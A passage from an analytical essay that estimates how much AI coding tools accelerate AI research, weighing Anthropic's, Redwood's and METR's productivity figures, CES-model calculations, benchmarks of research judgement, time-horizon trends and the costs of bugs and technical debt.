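Under the last assumption, researchers choose their work sensibly, so if they choose to produce 8 times as much code, the extra code must have been worth the time it took. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of coding's share of researchers' time. If coding takes half their time, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

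Kwa then varies how well coding can substitute for other research work:

| Coding and other work | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute poorly (ρ = −1) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Cobb-Douglas | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Substitute very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work, because the increase in code output is fixed at eightfold. If code can't replace other work, researchers spend less time coding, so the tools must be extremely fast to produce that much code. If it can, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and more modest tools are enough. The uplift stays this steady partly because of a mathematical coincidence that applies when output has risen about 7.4 times, so it would vary more if the true increase were much smaller.

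The calculation also rules out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which each unit of research needs a fixed amount of code. Under that bottleneck, researchers who once spent half their time coding could at most double their output of useful code, however fast the tools became. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the estimated uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

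### How the uplift could be lower

Kwa considers three plausible reasons why the true uplift might still be below 2 times.

AI writes wordy code, which inflates line counts. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per finished pull request when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval). If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise amounts to about 4.4 times as much real code. If we also allow for differences in importance, the uplift is then between 1.84 and 2.08 times.

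Wordier code probably can't explain the whole rise. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models don't write much wordier code. But the code may have become more bloated if researchers no longer had time to read it.

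Another possibility is that much of the new code is barely useful. METR staff have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. The third possibility is that researchers divide their time poorly. They may write more code because it has become fun, or because a tool feels faster than it is, as it did to the developers in METR's trial.

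Several of these effects together could bring the uplift below 2 times even if each were moderate. For example, if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is worthless, useful code has risen 2.7 times and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.6 times. Kwa thinks the effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2 times, and gives a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

The assumed share of time spent coding matters just as much. If researchers spent only 30% of their time coding before AI, the same formula gives a speedup of 1.9 times, even if every new line is useful. Some of Anthropic's merged code is also for products such as Claude Code, which may bring in customers without improving the next model. But AI probably helps with more than coding. If it made all other work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 times.

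Researcher uplift speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. Using Redwood's exponents, Kwa calculates that a 2.83-fold uplift makes research 1.77 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim that progress had not doubled. Kwa's calculation requires a 3.5-fold uplift for progress to double, compared with 5.3-fold in Redwood's, because Kwa leaves out the share of progress that comes from larger training runs.

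### What a true fourfold gain would mean

Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research argued that such a gain, if real, would have radical implications. It interpreted the estimate to mean that Anthropic would value the AI as much as having its staff work four times as fast without it. That is much more useful than having four times as many employees, who would need to coordinate and couldn't directly continue one another's thinking.

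Redwood said a true fourfold gain would cut its median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding from 4 years to about 1.3. Its forecast for AI that matches people at AI research and development would fall from 5 years to 2.5. The forecasts would shorten mainly because such a gain would mean AI was already closer to these abilities than Redwood had thought, and less because progress would be faster from then on.

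Redwood didn't believe the figure and guessed that the true gain was about 1.55 times. It wanted Anthropic to explain what the survey had asked and how seriously people had taken it. The survey asked only about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. Even on those projects, someone could produce 4 times as much in the weeks when coding was the slow part, while the research team as a whole gained much less.

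Redwood Research also distinguishes its definition from two others, which measure how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI and what fraction of the work AI does. In a reply on Redwood's blog, a reader objects that both measures seem relatively useless because AI changes what work a company chooses to do, as with Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic.

Anthropic had also argued that any acceleration before Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and so didn't count against the new one. Redwood thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce a larger one.

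METR's November assessment made large gains in labour more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the formula that Redwood uses, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate of a doubling to the labour it would require:

1. Progress comes from better methods and larger training runs. If AI doubled progress by improving methods alone, methods would have to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
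2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power. If the two are equally important and computing power is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
3. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each new improvement takes more work. Keeping up the faster pace might therefore need about 10 times the labour by now.

The result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but this isn't strong confirmation because the result depends on using a Cobb-Douglas function. With ρ = −1 instead, no amount of labour could make methods improve 3 times as fast.

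Step 2 also ignores any extra computing power for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a lab's researchers become faster, the lab has a strong incentive to increase their computing power proportionally. With Redwood's exponents, doubling the pace of research through labour alone would require labour to increase to about 3.5 times its previous level. If the lab also doubles its computing power for experiments, doubling labour is enough.

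Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the computing power that researchers use to test ideas is a separate input. Tadepalli infers Anthropic's behavior from its incentives, and data on what it actually did would be stronger evidence. If AI's help was the reason for buying more chips, some of the progress from those chips is also indirectly due to AI.

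### Whether research judgement is still the bottleneck

If AI handles the coding, the pace of AI progress depends more on research judgement, the ability to choose which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. Anthropic tested models on one part of this judgement using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual step.

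Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% the following April. Anthropic picked moments where the researchers had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. Even a model with worse judgement could do well on a sample chosen this way.

Anthropic acknowledges this, and also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong. The models won only about 20% of those. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest would beat the researcher about 24% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models faced the same kind of moments, though with 129 of them, chance could account for several of the 13 points. A model that can suggest a better step when a researcher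 is stuck is useful even if it shouldn't make the decisions.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared AI with human experts more directly. Their benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or adjusting a model to withstand hostile prompts, and separates judgement from coding:

1. The model under test reads the problem and describes an experiment, but doesn't write any code for it.
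2. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result.
3. The model interprets the result and designs the next experiment. It continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the tasks under the same conditions and without AI advice. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which roughly means it could reach the same result with less than half the computing time. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

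Efficiency of this kind has the same effect as extra computing power. In the CES formula with ρ = −1, four times the labour gave 1.6 times the progress. If each hour of computing also yielded 2.3 times as much, progress would be 2.9 times as fast. Good judgement could therefore ease the limit that computing power places on the gains from faster coding. This calculation assumes that the model's advantage applies to a lab's real research and that the lab's own researchers are no better than the experts in the study.

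Models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The efficiency gains are very valuable to a lab that is short of chips, though the trend in quality may be more relevant to one that needs an original idea.

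Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimates into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. If the trend continued and applied to research at the leading labs, the median forecast for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution. They designed the *TasteVal* tasks to be easy to check, with quick feedback. They also gave the AI models the problems, so *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

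AI does worse when it has to make that choice. To build the *TASTE* benchmark (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals and kept the pairs on which people tended to agree. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that.

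METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) found a similar split outside AI research. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

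So the bottleneck has probably narrowed from research judgement in general to choosing problems and assessing results that are hard to check. Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if this bottleneck remains, because breakthrough ideas are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

Anthropic also says that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and everything else became instant, researchers would be 20 times as productive under Amdahl's law. But with fixed computing power and ρ = −1, they would make only 1.9 times as much progress. So even if Anthropic is right about judgement, the availability of chips could determine how much faster the company moves.

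### Checking against the observed pace

These calculations should roughly match how quickly models are improving. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. Horizons used to double about every seven months and now double about every four, so they grow roughly 8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024. A year later, Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about 90 minutes, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks.

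Progress has clearly become faster, but this doesn't show that AI-written code was the reason. Labs were also spending more on chips and staff, and they had expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. This method works best on tasks a computer can check automatically, as many of METR's are. Horizons could therefore have grown faster even if people had still written all the code.

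The timing also fits poorly with the simple explanation that coding tools sped up AI progress. In a forum comment, Popst argues that capabilities sped up at least 18 months before coding tools helped researchers much, citing Epoch AI's finding that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's three examples fit this argument. They imply that horizons doubled about four and a half times in the year to March 2025, before most developers used agents, and only three times in the year after, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

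Popst suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because labs were expanding new methods from a very low starting point and further expansion will be much more expensive. METR's November assessment partly answers the objection about timing. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which already included most of the earlier acceleration. If its estimate is right, progress sped up a second time, just as agents became capable of long tasks. But a second round of expensive new training methods could also explain that speedup.

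Benchmark horizons also may not reflect real research well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. For the same models at 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

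Part of that gap may come from the 80% requirement. If a fifth of the requests at a company are vague or impossible, a model has to complete all the others to be 80% reliable, even on short tasks. Naam also converted general benchmark scores into horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. Still, the gap is so large that a fourfold rise in the benchmark horizon doesn't necessarily mean a fourfold rise in the research an agent can do alone.

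METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, show that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that models are weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding. According to Lorica, METR's assessment of Anthropic also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be evidence against computing power or judgement setting a low limit on progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

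### Where bugs, debt and lost skill enter the arithmetic

Any measurement of a lab's actual pace already includes the harm that bad code has done so far. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, that is the rate after delays from bugs, review queues and wasted experiments. Estimates based on lines of code or staff opinion miss some of these delays, so they need to be corrected.

How much a bug slows AI progress depends on whether it wastes researchers' labour or computing power. Suppose AI has quadrupled researchers' labour, computing power is fixed and ρ = −1, so progress is 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. If fixing bugs takes up a fifth of the researchers' labour, progress falls to 1.52 times. If bugs instead make a fifth of all experiments worthless, effective computing power falls to 0.8 of its original level and progress to 1.33 times. A program that crashes at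 once wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, but one that runs for three days on the wrong data and produces a believable chart does much more harm, because the lab can't easily replace the computing time.

Technical debt mostly slows later coding, so it matters less when coding is already a small part of the work. In the 100-hour project, if untidy code cut the coding speedup from 8 times to 4, the overall speedup would fall only from 1.36 to 1.29 times. The harm is greater if researchers need extra hours to understand the code before they can interpret a result. Ten extra hours would add as much time as the extra review in the table. The harm would be greatest in the shared programs that train every model, since a lab uses them for years.

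Lost skill could weaken research judgement, the most valuable part of the process. A researcher who no longer reads code closely may not notice that a surprising gain comes from a bug, and may use weeks of computing time following it up. None of the studies of AI and learning measured research judgement, so the size of this effect is unknown. If it made a lab's experiments 10% less informative, the 1.6 times in the earlier example would fall to 1.47.
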